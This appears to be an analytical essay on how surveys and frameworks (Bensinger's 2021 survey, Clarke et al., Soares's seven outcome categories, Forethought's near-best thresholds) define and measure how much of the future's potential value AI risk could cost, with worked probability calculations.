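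In a note explaining "could have been" in the safety-research question, Bensinger asked respondents to compare our future with that of a world as similar as possible to ours, except that its civilization puts a huge effort into technical safety. He suggested imagining ten thousand top researchers, copied into computers, who work together on the problem for what feels to them like 200 years, well before anyone builds AGI. He did not mean a world where God hands us a perfect program, but he let respondents treat the two as equivalent if they thought the practical result was the same.

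The 100% mark for this question is therefore lower than attainable value, and possibly a lot lower. If C is the value of the future in the better-prepared world, the relevant fraction is

(A − E) / (C − E)

where A is again the value of the actual future and E that of an empty universe. Suppose the better-prepared world would reach only half of attainable value, because its people solve alignment and then quarrel over the galaxies. A future with v = 0.4 would keep 80% of what a huge research effort could have secured, and few people would call that drastically less.

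One reader, who wrote down an answer before the results came out, raised it from 2.5% to 4% after reading the note. The note also made the question feel "a bit weird" to this reader, because with that much time the ten thousand researchers would surely notice that the biggest remaining problems weren't technical and end up doing moral philosophy and political science under another name.

The misalignment question did not specify a baseline. A respondent who answered 0.6 and 0.8 (here and below, the safety-research answer comes first) asked whether to compare the default with a world where AI systems somehow do what their deployers want, or to compare that world with one where humanity merely makes a serious effort at alignment. The respondent chose the comparison with the default. Another respondent asked whether "wanted" meant people's current values or the values they would hold after reflection,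 which is the gap that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is supposed to bridge.

Another respondent, who answered 0.15 and 0.5, included in their estimates futures in which human preferences are too incoherent for any lasting win to be possible. In those futures, an AI can only mould people's preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfy them. The respondent rightly doubted that this was a central example of lost value, because if there is no fact about what humanity would want on reflection, there may be no maximum value to measure the loss against.

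The largest shift came from a respondent who answered 0.1 and 0.5. A future close to the best possible may need advanced AI, so a world that never builds any loses most of its potential value. The AI systems in that world also fail, in a loose sense, to do what people want, but only because they aren't capable enough. The respondent's 50% became about 15% on a narrower reading that left such cases out, even though their expectations hadn't changed.

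### The answers

Across all 44 people, Bensinger reports a mean of about 0.3 on the safety-research question and 0.4 on the misalignment question, with medians of 0.2 and 0.3. One person answered 0.019 and 0.02, while another answered 0.98 and 0.96.

Much of the spread ran between organisations, as the breakdown below shows.

| Respondents | Safety research, mean | Safety research, median | Misalignment, mean | Misalignment, median |
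|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named MIRI (5) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Named another organisation (22) | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Everyone (44) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The 17 people who named no organisation had a mean of 0.45 and a median of 0.35 on the misalignment question. OpenAI's respondents were less worried than most, with a mean of 0.21. The average for "AI safety researchers" therefore depends a good deal on how many of them are from MIRI, although MIRI's five respondents are too few to say much about MIRI itself.

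In 2017, Bensinger guessed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to the safety-research question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did so, as did 10 of the 15 who did technical safety research. He thought this partly reflected changes in the field since 2017 but admitted that it also cast doubt on his original claim. At least two of the others answered exactly 10%, and a slightly more generous reading of "drastically" could have moved them above it. Counting those two would raise the total to 13 of 19 (68%), which is still below 80%.

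### How much is "drastically"?

A respondent who gave 0.2 to both questions found the phrase "drastically less than it could have been" confusing. It could describe a future that is far better than the present but could have been drastically better still, or one in which we destroy the world or end up with something much worse than nothing. The respondent was "trying to split the difference" and would have given a higher answer for the first meaning and a lower one for the second.

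If the two answers would have been 0.35 and 0.05, the 0.2 halfway between them is not this person's probability of either outcome. In the results, it looks the same as a 0.2 from someone who had one definite threshold in mind. Only one person reported doing this, but others may have done it without saying so.

One reader of the results had a different problem and, after several rereadings, still couldn't tell whether the loss was meant to be relative or absolute. A future 99.9% as good as it could have been is pretty solid in relative terms, but if the total is astronomically large, the missing 0.1% is too, and losing it might well count as drastic in absolute terms.

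Bensinger had meant a relative loss. He pointed to the word "overall" and to the survey's title, which every respondent saw and which mentioned existential risk. He said an absolute reading would be useless because almost any small mistake could have enormous consequences on an absolute scale. By his understanding, each day we delay colonizing space loses us hundreds of thousands of stars. This seems right, but a relative reading still needs a threshold, and the reader went on to ask how large the loss had to be.

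Bensinger himself set a high threshold. He thought that losing one galaxy would not be an existential catastrophe, that losing 0.1% of the future's value would be very bad but not quite one, and that losing 10% of all reachable galaxies clearly would be. If value is proportional to galaxies, his threshold is about 0.9. The reader replied that some people who care about the long-term future would regard 90% of the possible value as basically a win, and that some respondents might have taken "drastically" to mean a loss of more than 30% or 50%. Someone else guessed that most people would take the word to mean destroying the vast majority of our potential, leaving perhaps 10% or less, and quoted Ord's "very little remains" in support.

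A future that keeps half of its value would be an existential catastrophe by Bensinger's standard but not by the standard attributed to Ord. It would also meet the 20% threshold in Yudkowsky's market.

The reader also tried to infer a number from Bostrom's earlier work. On Bostrom's figures, a century's delay would lose about one ten-millionth of the future's value. The reader could infer only that a loss this small isn't drastic, which rules out very few possible thresholds.

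Bensinger looked up Bostrom's categories and agreed that Bostrom's idea was closer to Ord's than to his own, since a "flawed realization" achieves only a small fraction of what was possible. He thought it was perhaps just as well that he had left his "nonstandard" definition out of the survey, because without it respondents had probably answered with something closer to Ord's in mind.

He still preferred his own line because he often needed to distinguish a loss of 40% from a loss of 0.4%, and hardly ever a loss of 90% from a loss of 40%. A line between 40% and 90% made more sense for deaths, because a disaster that kills 90% of humanity seemed to him much more likely to end in permanent collapse than one that kills 40%. He knew of no similar jump for losses of the future's value. He suggested calling losses of 5% or more "hyperastronomical" catastrophes. The person who had quoted Ord preferred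 to keep the existing term "trajectory change" for losses short of near-total ones and specify the size of the loss.

The two disagreed about which distinction deserves its own term, but neither claimed that value changes in kind at 10% or at 90%. A survey respondent can't be expected to guess which distinction the question writer would choose.

### Would a number have changed the answers?

Bensinger deliberately left "drastically less" vague so that people wouldn't fixate on the details. He argued that whether the line is a loss of 80% or 50% doesn't matter to anyone who thinks a failure with AGI almost always destroys 98% or more of the future's value.

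The exact meaning of "drastically less" matters little for a forecaster who expects misaligned AI to destroy either almost all of the future's value or very little of it. Suppose she puts 29% on losing at least 98% of that value, 1% on losing between 10% and 50%, and 70% on losing less than 10%. Her answer to the misalignment question is 29% if "drastically" means losing more than 50%, and 30% if it means losing more than 10%. The meaning matters more for a forecaster who thinks intermediate losses are likelier. If he puts 10% on losing more than 90%, 10% on losing between 50% and 90%, and 20% on losing between 10% and 50%, his answer is 10%, 20% or 40%, depending on whether he thinks Bensinger meant a loss of more than 90%, 50% or 10%.

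The second forecaster's view isn't absurd. A misaligned AI might keep a third of the galaxies for some purpose of its own and leave the rest to us, or several AI systems might fail in ways that people can partly repair. Safety researchers disagree about whether partial failures are likely, so a survey of their views shouldn't assume an answer. The respondent who answered 0.98 and 0.96 allowed only a "remote possibility" that people would deliberately salvage a small amount of value, which fits Bensinger's view. But the respondent who split the difference clearly thought that the choice of reading mattered.

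Another reader worried that any question about falling short of maximum potential would draw especially high probabilities, because humans are unlikely to set things up perfectly and small differences in the set-up might have huge effects later. Bensinger replied that he had avoided "less than maximum potential" for that sort of reason, which is also why his note ruled out the perfect program as a baseline. However, the reader's worry still partly applies to a threshold as strict as his own 0.9.

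Bensinger later conceded that he might do it differently if he ran the survey again. He said it would be "nice to have a number" because that would make expected value easier to calculate, and he agreed that he would probably have asked about a drastic reduction of more than X%.

Readers suggested two changes. One reader proposed asking for the probability at some of the thresholds 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%. This reader could imagine most safety researchers giving nearly identical answers at every threshold, but could also imagine large differences, and thought it worth finding out which. The other suggestion was to drop probabilities and ask what fraction of the future's value people expected to be lost.

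The two are related. Let L be the fraction of value lost. If L always lies between 0 and 1, the expected loss is the area under the curve of threshold probabilities:

E[L] = ∫ P(L > x) dx, from x = 0 to x = 1

Suppose a respondent gives these answers.

| Loss of more than | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 60% | 45% | 20% | 12% | 10% |

Between any two thresholds, the curve must lie between the two answers, and adding up the pieces gives an expected loss between 18% and 34%. If the respondent had given only the 20% probability of losing more than half, the expected loss could have been anywhere from 10% to 60%. A few extra thresholds therefore provide much of the information that asking for the expected loss would. They also show whether the loss comes from rare disasters or common shortfalls, whereas an expected loss of 20% could mean either a 20% chance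 of losing everything or a certain loss of a fifth.

Asking for the expected loss takes into account futures worse than an empty universe, where L is greater than 1. An answer at the 99% threshold doesn't show whether L exceeds 1. But a small chance of an extremely bad future could make up most of the expected loss, and people may find an expected loss harder to estimate than a probability.

The proposer of the threshold question also recognized that if each person were asked about all five thresholds, their early answers would influence the later ones. A surveyor could give each person two thresholds chosen at random, but with 44 respondents, each threshold would get only about 18 answers.

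### A similar survey with a lower answer

In August 2020, nine months before Bensinger's survey, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed many of the same people. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) reports that they contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 (56%) replied. The three mostly wanted to know which kinds of catastrophe researchers found likely, but they also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The mean answer was 0.23 and the median 0.10, according to results one of them gave in the discussion of Bensinger's survey.

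The three researchers used Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential catastrophe, which covers more than extinction. They counted a catastrophe as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. They explicitly included futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

That covers many more causes than Bensinger's misalignment question, including war between countries and deliberate misuse. It may also cover catastrophes that an aligned AGI would have prevented. A commenter on the Clarke survey gave the example of a nuclear war that ruins everything in a world where nobody has built AGI by 2050. The researchers had intended to include such cases but agreed that their instructions left this unclear, and one respondent recalled being unsure whether to count them.

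The survey also asked people to assume that an AI catastrophe had happened and estimate how likely various scenarios were to have caused it. The scenarios differed in how much was lost. In the "Superintelligence" scenario, a single hostile system takes over and the future contains "very little of what we value". In another, influence-seeking AI systems drive humans to extinction or leave them with no influence over the future. In a third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and humanity permanently loses "some influence". That loss could be mild or terrible. Only a terrible loss strictly qualifies, because the question presupposes an existential catastrophe, but a respondent could easily think that mild losses count too.

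The median respondent put a total of 50% on those three scenarios, which are the ones closest to Bensinger's misalignment question. Multiplying 0.23 by 50% gives about 0.12, compared with an average of 0.40 among Bensinger's respondents. This calculation is rough because it multiplies a mean by a median, and because people who expect a catastrophe may also be the ones who think misalignment would cause it. Even if misalignment caused every catastrophe, the comparable figure could not exceed 0.23.

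### Explaining the gap

The Clarke survey produced a much lower number, even though it counted more causes. It should have produced the higher one if the two groups had held the same beliefs and understood "existential catastrophe" and "drastically less" in the same way.

Chance probably doesn't explain all of the 0.17 difference between the two surveys' means. If individual answers had a standard deviation of about 0.3 in both surveys, which is a guess, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.06. The actual difference is nearly three times that. This calculation ignores the people who didn't reply, who may have differed from those who did.

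The share of MIRI staff explains more of the difference between the surveys. Five of the 27 people who named an affiliation in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, against one of 43 in the Clarke survey. Leaving out those five lowers the mean on the misalignment question from 0.40 to about 0.35. Some of the people who named no affiliation may also have worked at MIRI, but the 22 who named another organisation had a mean of 0.28. Their median was 0.26, more than twice the Clarke survey's 0.10. MIRI staff might therefore account for much of the gap between the means, but they explain little of the gap between the medians.

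Other differences between the groups are harder to assess. Clarke and colleagues invited people from more organisations, some of them less focused on AGI, and looked for researchers who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk. They left out OpenAI, whose staff gave Bensinger comparatively low answers, so its absence should have raised their average. Bensinger suspected that people who had followed his earlier online argument might have anchored on it or wanted to please a surveyor known for his high estimates, but neither effect can be detected from the survey results.

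One of the Clarke survey's authors pointed out that the two phrases were supposed to mean roughly the same thing, but that "drastically less than it could have been" sounds more likely to happen than "existential catastrophe". People can picture a disappointing future without picturing a disaster. But the Clarke definition includes "drastically short of our full potential" toward the end, which is nearly Bensinger's phrase. The wording can explain much of the gap only if many respondents didn't read that far or didn't take it in.

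The same author thought this quite possible, since survey respondents often skip clarifications, and suggested that some people had mistaken existential catastrophe for extinction. Bensinger recalled making the same mistake when he first joined the community. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a widely read blog post about the Clarke survey, correctly gives the median as a roughly 10% chance of AI-related catastrophe, but its closing summary describes this as a 10% chance that "unaligned AI will result in human extinction". Extinction is a much narrower outcome, so respondents would presumably have given it a lower probability. If some of them had confused the two when answering, their answers would have been too low. The blog post shows that a well-informed reader can make this mistake, but not how many respondents did.

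The answer format may also have mattered. Bensinger let people type in any probability. Clarke and colleagues had them choose from a list running from 0.0001% to 100%, in which Bensinger counted fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. The middle option was 20%. People who are unsure of their own view may take the middle of a list as a sign of what is normal, and many respondents were unsure. Bensinger's often noted that their numbers were unstable, and those in the Clarke survey reported a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6 in their scenario estimates. An effect of the format would help explain the gap between the surveys, but its size can't be determined from either one.

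The comparison can't isolate the effect of the definition because the two surveys differed in how they described the outcome, which causes they counted, whom they reached, who was asking and how people gave their answers. One reader, who had collected about fifteen earlier estimates of existential risk from AI, ranked Bensinger's results about fourth highest. He or she considered most of these explanations but was still confused about where the difference came from.

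To isolate the effect of the definition, a survey would have to split one group of researchers at random and change only the description of the bad outcome. Again assuming a standard deviation of 0.3, each half would need roughly 140 people to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points. Neither survey invited that many people in total. Asking everyone both versions would take fewer people, but they would probably try to make their second answer consistent with their first.

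Other people quote the results without the disputed phrase. *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, gives Bensinger's medians of 20% and 30% as probabilities of "x-risk", next to figures from surveys of machine-learning researchers about "really bad outcomes (such as human extinction)". Readers of the list would have no reason to suspect that a respondent behind the 20% might have been thinking of a future far better than the present.

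When a reader asked whether more surveys of this kind would follow, Bensinger called his a one-off. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) listed six surveys of AI experts but only two of specialists in AI safety and governance, presumably the two from 2021. No survey since then appears to have asked such specialists about the value of the future using a numerical threshold.

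## Soares and Bensinger's seven outcome categories, from strong utopia to strong dystopia

The year after his survey, Bensinger sorted possible futures into seven categories by value and asked Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, how likely each one was in four scenarios. Only the boundary between the best and second-best categories is defined by a percentage, 95% of potential value. For most of the lower boundaries, the respondent has to judge whether the future would be at least as good as a described world.

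Soares published his answers in a 2022 essay arguing that humanity needs superintelligent AI to reach an amazing future, but would probably lose everything by building it without knowing how to align it. He called his numbers "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff", so they are weak evidence about the future, but they are more useful for showing how one person's answers change with the threshold for an acceptable outcome.

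### The categories

| Category | What the future is like |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | It achieves at least 95% of its potential value |
| Weak Utopia | It falls short of 95%, but is at least as good as reachable space full of glorious, merely human civilizations |
| Pretty Good | It is worse than that, but at least as good as reachable space full of lives like that of a fairly happy person of 2022 |
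| Conscious Meh | It is worse than that, but no worse than an empty universe, and contains a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | It falls in the same range, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | It is worse than an empty universe, but not nearly as bad as possible |
| Strong Dystopia | It is about as bad as physically possible |

In the merely human civilizations, people have minds like ours but better lives. Far fewer bad things happen to them for no reason, and they come closer to realizing their potential. Both worlds described run on computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, so they have enormous numbers of digital inhabitants.

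"Reachable space" is Soares's "universe-shard", the part of the universe that we could reach before meeting either the limit set by cosmic expansion or the well-defended border of an advanced alien civilization. Soares suggests that alien borders may limit us to the stars within about 250 million light-years of Earth. By rough arithmetic, that sphere holds about three millionths of the volume that a ship leaving now could reach at close to the speed of light. A civilization that used the sphere perfectly would be a Strong Utopia if the 100% mark takes the aliens into account. If the mark ignores them, and value is proportional to volume, the same civilization has a v of about 0.000003.

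Soares doesn't think value is simply proportional to volume. He suspects that a smaller shard with alien neighbours would be better than a larger one without them, because much of the value could come from the two civilizations getting to know each other.

### Soares's probabilities

In the first scenario, where humans solve all the problems of aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want, Soares puts practically all his probability on Strong Utopia. One reader objected that this scenario is good by definition and the one with misaligned AI is bad by definition. The reply was that most people would agree about the first scenario, and that any who didn't would probably be using words like "ideally" or "good" differently, which is worth finding out before comparing their other answers. Soares's estimate also has little bearing on alignment as developers currently practise it. An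 AI system that helpfully does whatever a user asks would not meet the definition, since its users may want the wrong things.

If superintelligence is misaligned, Soares gives about a 90% chance of a universe with hardly any conscious experience and about a 10% chance of something better than an empty universe. He expects such a system to kill everyone and fill space with something simple and worthless, such as tiny molecular squiggles. But the scenario is broader than that. Another respondent took "misaligned" to cover any AI that permanently takes control and does something other than exactly what we wanted, even if the result is fairly close. A respondent who thinks such near misses are common should be more optimistic about this scenario than Soares is.

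The second scenario has humans limping along forever without advanced AI or radical improvements to their intelligence. Soares thinks this is implausible and supposes, for the sake of the question, that we live in a simulation whose operators keep stopping us. He expects aliens to overrun us in 50% of these futures, a misaligned AI built by aliens to do so in 30%, and humans to keep control in only 20%. For that last fifth, he gives these odds, in the order of the categories:

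10 : 50 : 2 : 5 : 5 : 1 : about 0

Dividing each number by their total, 73, turns the odds into probabilities. Strong Utopia gets 10/73, or 13.7%, and Weak Utopia gets 50/73, or 68.5%. "About 0" means more than zero but less than 0.5%. The table gives the other probabilities next to the odds for all futures without superintelligence. Bensinger rounded those odds, which add up to 33.

| Category | Odds if humans keep control | Probability | Odds overall | Probability |
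|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 10 | 14% | 1 | 3% |
| Weak Utopia | 50 | 68% | 5 | 15% |
| Pretty Good | 2 | 3% | 7 | 21% |
| Conscious Meh | 5 | 7% | 5 | 15% |
| Unconscious Meh | 5 | 7% | 14 | 42% |
| Weak Dystopia | 1 | 1% | 1 | 3% |
| Strong Dystopia | about 0 | 0% | about 0 | 0% |

The probability of an acceptable outcome is the sum of every category at or above the line.

| Worst outcome that counts as acceptable | If humans keep control | Overall |
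|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 14% | 3% |
| Weak Utopia | 82% | 18% |
| Pretty Good | 85% | 39% |
| Anything no worse than an empty universe | 99% | 97% |

If humans keep control, Soares puts the chance of an acceptable outcome at 14% when the threshold is Strong Utopia and 82% when it is Weak Utopia. Depending on the threshold, he could use the same estimates to say that humanity would probably fail without superintelligence or that it would probably do fine if left alone. Lowering the threshold from Weak Utopia to Pretty Good adds only 3 percentage points if humans keep control, but 21 points overall, mostly because Soares thinks many aliens would do something fairly good with our part of the universe.

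His odds for the third scenario, in which a random alien species with its own aligned superintelligence takes over tomorrow, fit this explanation. We can estimate them by subtracting the futures controlled by humans or by alien-built AI from the overall figures, assuming that alien-built AI does about as badly as misaligned AI built by humans. This leaves around 35 to 40% on Pretty Good, roughly a quarter on each of the Meh categories, about 5% on Weak Dystopia and very little on either utopia. Any of these could be several points off because of the rounding.

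Soares ranks aliens above misaligned AI because evolution shaped them as it shaped us. Creatures that had to raise offspring and live in groups may care about a few of the things we care about, whereas developers train AI systems mainly to be capable. He admits he is generalizing from one evolved intelligent species.

The overall figures also depend heavily on his 80% chance of an alien takeover. He argues that if intelligent life were rare, we should expect to find ourselves at a random point in the universe's history. If it is common, expanding civilizations will soon take all the resources, so new intelligent species can only appear early. Humans seem to be early, which suggests that other intelligent species exist.

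A commenter doubted that meeting aliens would mean losing to them. The commenter had seen an estimate that contact was 500 million years away, and thought people could reach the limits of technology within one million years, partly by raising human intelligence a little each generation. The reply was that unaided minds would reach the limits of their understanding well before the limits of what is possible, and that a superintelligence would outmanoeuvre them even with the same number of ships. If the chance of a takeover were 20% instead of 80% and nothing else changed, the overall probability of Weak Utopia or better would rise from 18% to about 66%.

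### What is a described world worth?

People can picture a universe full of fairly happy lives because they know people who live them, and may live one themselves. They can compare a possible future with that universe without first deciding what the best possible future would contain. Most people would have very little basis for judging whether a future keeps 3% or 30% of attainable value. If someone discovered that the best future is a thousand times better than anyone had thought, every percentage would also have to be recalculated, while the described universe would be no better or worse than before.

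The drawback is that nobody knows where the described worlds lie on the percentage scale. A blank spreadsheet of the seven categories illustrates the problem by defining two of them numerically. Pretty Good means filling the universe with lives between 1 and 100 times as good as current human lives, and Weak Utopia means more than 100 times as good. Suppose the best possible use of the universe is M times as good as filling it with lives as good as ours. Pretty Good then starts at v = 1/M and Weak Utopia at v = 100/M.

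| M | Pretty Good starts at | Weak Utopia starts at |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

If M is 200, every Weak Utopia meets the 20% value threshold in Yudkowsky's market. If M is a million, the category runs from 0.01% to 95% of attainable value, and most of that range, measured in orders of magnitude, falls below the threshold. If M is 100 or less, the category is empty, because nothing can be more than 100 times as good as our lives.

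We therefore can't tell from Soares's 68% how much value he expects. Assuming humans keep control and futures below Weak Utopia are worth nothing, his expected v could be as low as 0.13, if Weak Utopias are worth almost nothing, or as high as 0.79, if they are all worth just under 95% of attainable value. P(v ≥ 0.2) could be anywhere from 14% to 82%.

Some of his remarks point to the lower end. He has a "vague intuition" that value drops by a big factor at each step from aligned superintelligence to unaided humans, to aliens, and to misaligned AI. He also writes that giving up superintelligence would probably make the future orders of magnitude worse. But if humans keep control, the expected value can't fall that far, since a 14% chance of at least 95% of the value already comes to more than a tenth of the maximum. Overall, still ignoring the dystopias, a 3% chance of Strong Utopia guarantees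 an expected v of almost 0.03, so the loss can't exceed a factor of about 35, or one and a half orders of magnitude.

The commenter who doubted that aliens would defeat us also thought there was "a lot of room" between losing 5% of the future's value and losing 95%. Even if somebody solves alignment, the commenter thought, a more or less random leader or company board may end up in charge, and we could lose anywhere from 20 or 30% of the value to far more than all of it. The reply was that selfishness can't explain such losses, because everyone now alive could have all they wanted for themselves with less than a hundredth of one galaxy, so even a selfish ruler would have no selfish reason to spoil the rest. In the reply's analogy, capturing 1% of the value is like getting 999 digits right on a combination lock with 1,000, and anyone who gets that far will probably get the last digit too.

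If that is right, hardly any futures are worth between 1% and 95% of attainable value. Almost all of the 68% probability on Weak Utopia would then have to be on futures worth less than 1%, and P(v ≥ 0.2) would be close to 14%. This would probably surprise a reader who hears that humans would have an 82% chance of some kind of utopia. The commenter's view, which the definitions also allow, would put much more of the category above 20%.

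A surveyor can place a described world on the scale by offering a gamble. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* describes a "common-sense utopia" where everyone can be wonderfully happy and free, bargaining has replaced war, and Earth is a natural paradise. The choice is between this world for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Intuitively, the certain option seems much better. For someone who maximizes expected value and assigns extinction a value of zero, preferring it means that the common-sense utopia has a v above 0.1. The surveyor can then raise the 10% until the respondent is indifferent between the two options. If that happens at 60%, v is 0.6.

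The same method would work for the two worlds Soares and Bensinger describe. But people may refuse to gamble with extinction because they dislike risk or care especially about those who would die, in which case their answers would partly measure their caution.

A short description also leaves out facts that could change a world's value enormously. *p utopia is more important than p doom* treats a future in which superintelligence follows ordinary human values as worth almost nothing next to utopia. A critic pointed out that its calculation allowed only 10 billion people per star, fewer than forecasters expect on Earth alone without any help from AI. Soares and Bensinger avoid this problem by filling space with computronium, but they don't specify how varied the lives are. Forethought's *The Saturation View* points out that on many theories of population ethics, the best future would probably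 consist almost entirely of identical copies of a few kinds of being. MacAskill defends a different view, on which near-duplicates of an existing life add less and less value, up to a limit. On his view, the fairly happy lives of the Pretty Good benchmark would be worth far less if they were all much the same than if they were equally happy but very different.

Even a longer description may not produce agreement. A commenter on *stratified utopia 2* thought the utopia it described would throw away more than 90% of the universe's value "for no reason".

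### Whose values set the scale?

One reader started filling in probabilities but stopped, unsure whether to judge "value" by their own values, by what they would value after long reflection, or by some average of what all humans would value after reflection. The reader complained that the exercise was "stacking two questions on top of each other", since an answer combines a guess about which values are correct with a guess about what will happen, and leaves little room to discuss either. The second guess also depends on the first, because some values are harder to satisfy than others and people might not agree to pursue the correct ones even with an aligned superintelligence.

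Bensinger replied that respondents should judge which outcomes would really be better or worse by their own idea of what is good or valuable. He considers coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) a good rough guide to that. He takes the same approach to everyday moral questions, such as a tax on luxury goods, where he tries to estimate what he would think about fairness and compassion after more reflection.

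This makes the question answerable but gives each respondent a separate scale. Bensinger doesn't expect the scales to differ much, because he predicts that extrapolating from his brain alone would give the same final answers as extrapolating from everyone's. He expects that satisfying his selfish wishes would use almost none of the universe, and that he would want the rest to go to the welfare of others, whose wishes he would take into account.

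Others doubt that values would converge like this. A commenter on *some biases and selection effects in ai risk discourse* sees no reason why all humans should arrive at the same volition, and thinks that even one person's might depend on the order in which she considers things. The commenter adds that some people's utopias may be worse than death to others. A commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* accepts that disagreements may grow when people can push their values to extremes, but notes that human brains are very similar, that moral views have already converged a lot, and that people with different values can bargain. Bargaining can produce a future that everybody accepts, even if their scales of value still differ. If two people share the universe equally and each thinks the other's half is wasted, both will put v at 0.5.

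Soares judges outcomes by cosmopolitan value, which includes care for strange minds. He thinks this care is itself a human value, which we should keep even if the strange minds don't share it. He sees no other standard to appeal to, since any value that moves us to act has to be in us somewhere. He doesn't average what all possible minds want, because that would give weight to a machine that only wants paperclips. In one of his examples, a species of ant-people is about to wipe out a gentler, less advanced one. A good cosmopolitan cares about both and bargains for the victims' safety, without caring less about the victims to reach a compromise with the ant-people.

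Soares's guesses about aliens show how much this can affect an answer. He thinks the most common kind may be one that feels nothing but still builds something complex and beautiful, and that humanity might value such civilizations on reflection. Suppose two respondents agree completely about what will happen, and both expect aliens of this kind to take over. The first shares Soares's view and thinks the aliens' civilization would be better than a universe full of happy humans, so she answers Pretty Good. The second thinks only conscious experience has value, so he answers Unconscious Meh.

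### Averaging people's answers

Write P(w) for the probability that a respondent gives to a possible world w, such as the one with the unfeeling aliens. Her probability for a category k is then

P(k) = Σ P(w) × c(w, k), added up over all worlds w

where c(w, k) is 1 if she would put world w in category k and 0 if she wouldn't. The first factor is a forecast and the second is a value judgement. A survey that records only P(k) can't separate them.

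Suppose Anna and Ben both think there is a 70% chance that digital minds will replace humans. Anna would call that outcome a Strong Utopia, and Ben would call it a waste. If they see no other route to a Strong Utopia, she puts its probability at 70% and he puts it at 0%, for an average of 35%. Two people who agreed about values but expected different futures could give the same answers.

The difference matters because evidence can settle a disagreement about events, so people who share a scale should move towards the same answer as the future unfolds. But if digital minds replace humans, Anna's answer rises to 100% and Ben's stays at 0%, although neither doubts what happened. Their average of 50% is then the share of respondents who like the result, not the probability of any event.

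Multiplying the average forecast by the share of people who approve doesn't give the average answer if people's hopes and expectations are linked. Suppose Clara gives the digital future an 80% chance and would love it, while David gives it 20% and would hate it. Their answers for Strong Utopia are 80% and 0%, which average 40%. But multiplying their average forecast of 50% by their approval rate of 50% gives only 25%.

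A better survey would describe perhaps ten concrete futures and ask respondents how likely each is and where they would place it on the scale. Anyone could then average the forecasts and apply their own values to the result. This would be more work for respondents, and ten descriptions would still leave out most of what could happen.

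## Forethought's thresholds of 50% and 90% of the best feasible future

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for Forethought, MacAskill (2025) sets two thresholds as percentages of the value of a best feasible future. The definitions come from an essay he wrote with Fin Moorhouse. A best feasible future is one that humanity would achieve at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of its value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. Zero on the scale is human extinction with no morally valuable successor. Soares and Bensinger, by contrast, defined only one of their boundaries by a percentage and never specified what the best possible future was.

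### A percentile instead of a maximum

The theoretical maximum would be a poor choice for the 100% mark, because it would include futures that need more luck than any civilization will ever have. If the mark is instead set at the 99.99th percentile, about one future in ten thousand is at least that good, and a few can score above 100%.

The mark therefore depends on what people are likely to do. In a hypothetical example, the best use of the cosmic endowment is worth 1,000, and the other likely uses are worth at most 10. If the best use has a one in a thousand chance of happening, the mark is 1,000, and an outcome worth 10 has a v of 1%. If the chance is one in a hundred thousand, the mark drops to 10, and the same outcome is a best feasible future. Someone pessimistic about human wisdom may therefore give the same outcome a higher score than an optimist would. This can't happen in Yudkowsky's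 market, because its 100% mark is a success without mistakes, however unlikely that is.

Moorhouse and MacAskill set the percentile using the probabilities of an observer who knows much more than we do but still can't predict chaotic events. They don't use the reader's own probabilities, because then a reform that improved every possible future would also raise the 100% mark, and no future would look any closer to the best. They also don't want to assume a single objective distribution. Nobody has the observer's probabilities, so anyone who applies the 50% or 90% mark today has to guess where 100% is.

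Both percentages come with the qualification "if applicable" because some moral views don't allow them. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure a future's value using gambles between the best feasible future and extinction, like the one that placed the common-sense utopia on the scale. This works only for someone who can compare any two prospects and whose comparisons follow the standard axioms of expected utility theory. A person who thinks that a world of great art and a world of great friendships can't be ranked, even as equals, may be unable to say whether one has 90% of the other's value. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave such views aside without calling them unreasonable, and admit that they are assuming a lot.

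Forethought also claims nothing special for the 50% line, since going from 10% to 20% adds as much value as going from 45% to 55%. A 60% chance of eutopia, with extinction otherwise, is worth at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so it is better than any guaranteed future below 50%, including some that would seem wonderful to us. Forethought finds this counterintuitive, and adds that a gamble can be better in this sense and still be wrong to take.

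### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill uses the same scale to compare two ways of improving the future. Surviving (S) is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. An AI takeover that permanently disempowers humanity counts as not surviving, even if people live on.

If not surviving is worth zero, the expected value of the future is S × F. Making survival certain would raise it from SF to F, a gain of (1 − S)F. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it from SF to S, a gain of S(1 − F). The second gain divided by the first is

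S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F)

MacAskill illustrates this with S = 0.8 and F = 0.1. The gain from perfect flourishing is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times the gain from certain survival, 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as removing all the risk to survival. The ratio is 361 with S = 0.95 and F = 0.05, and 9,801 with S = 0.99 and F = 0.01.

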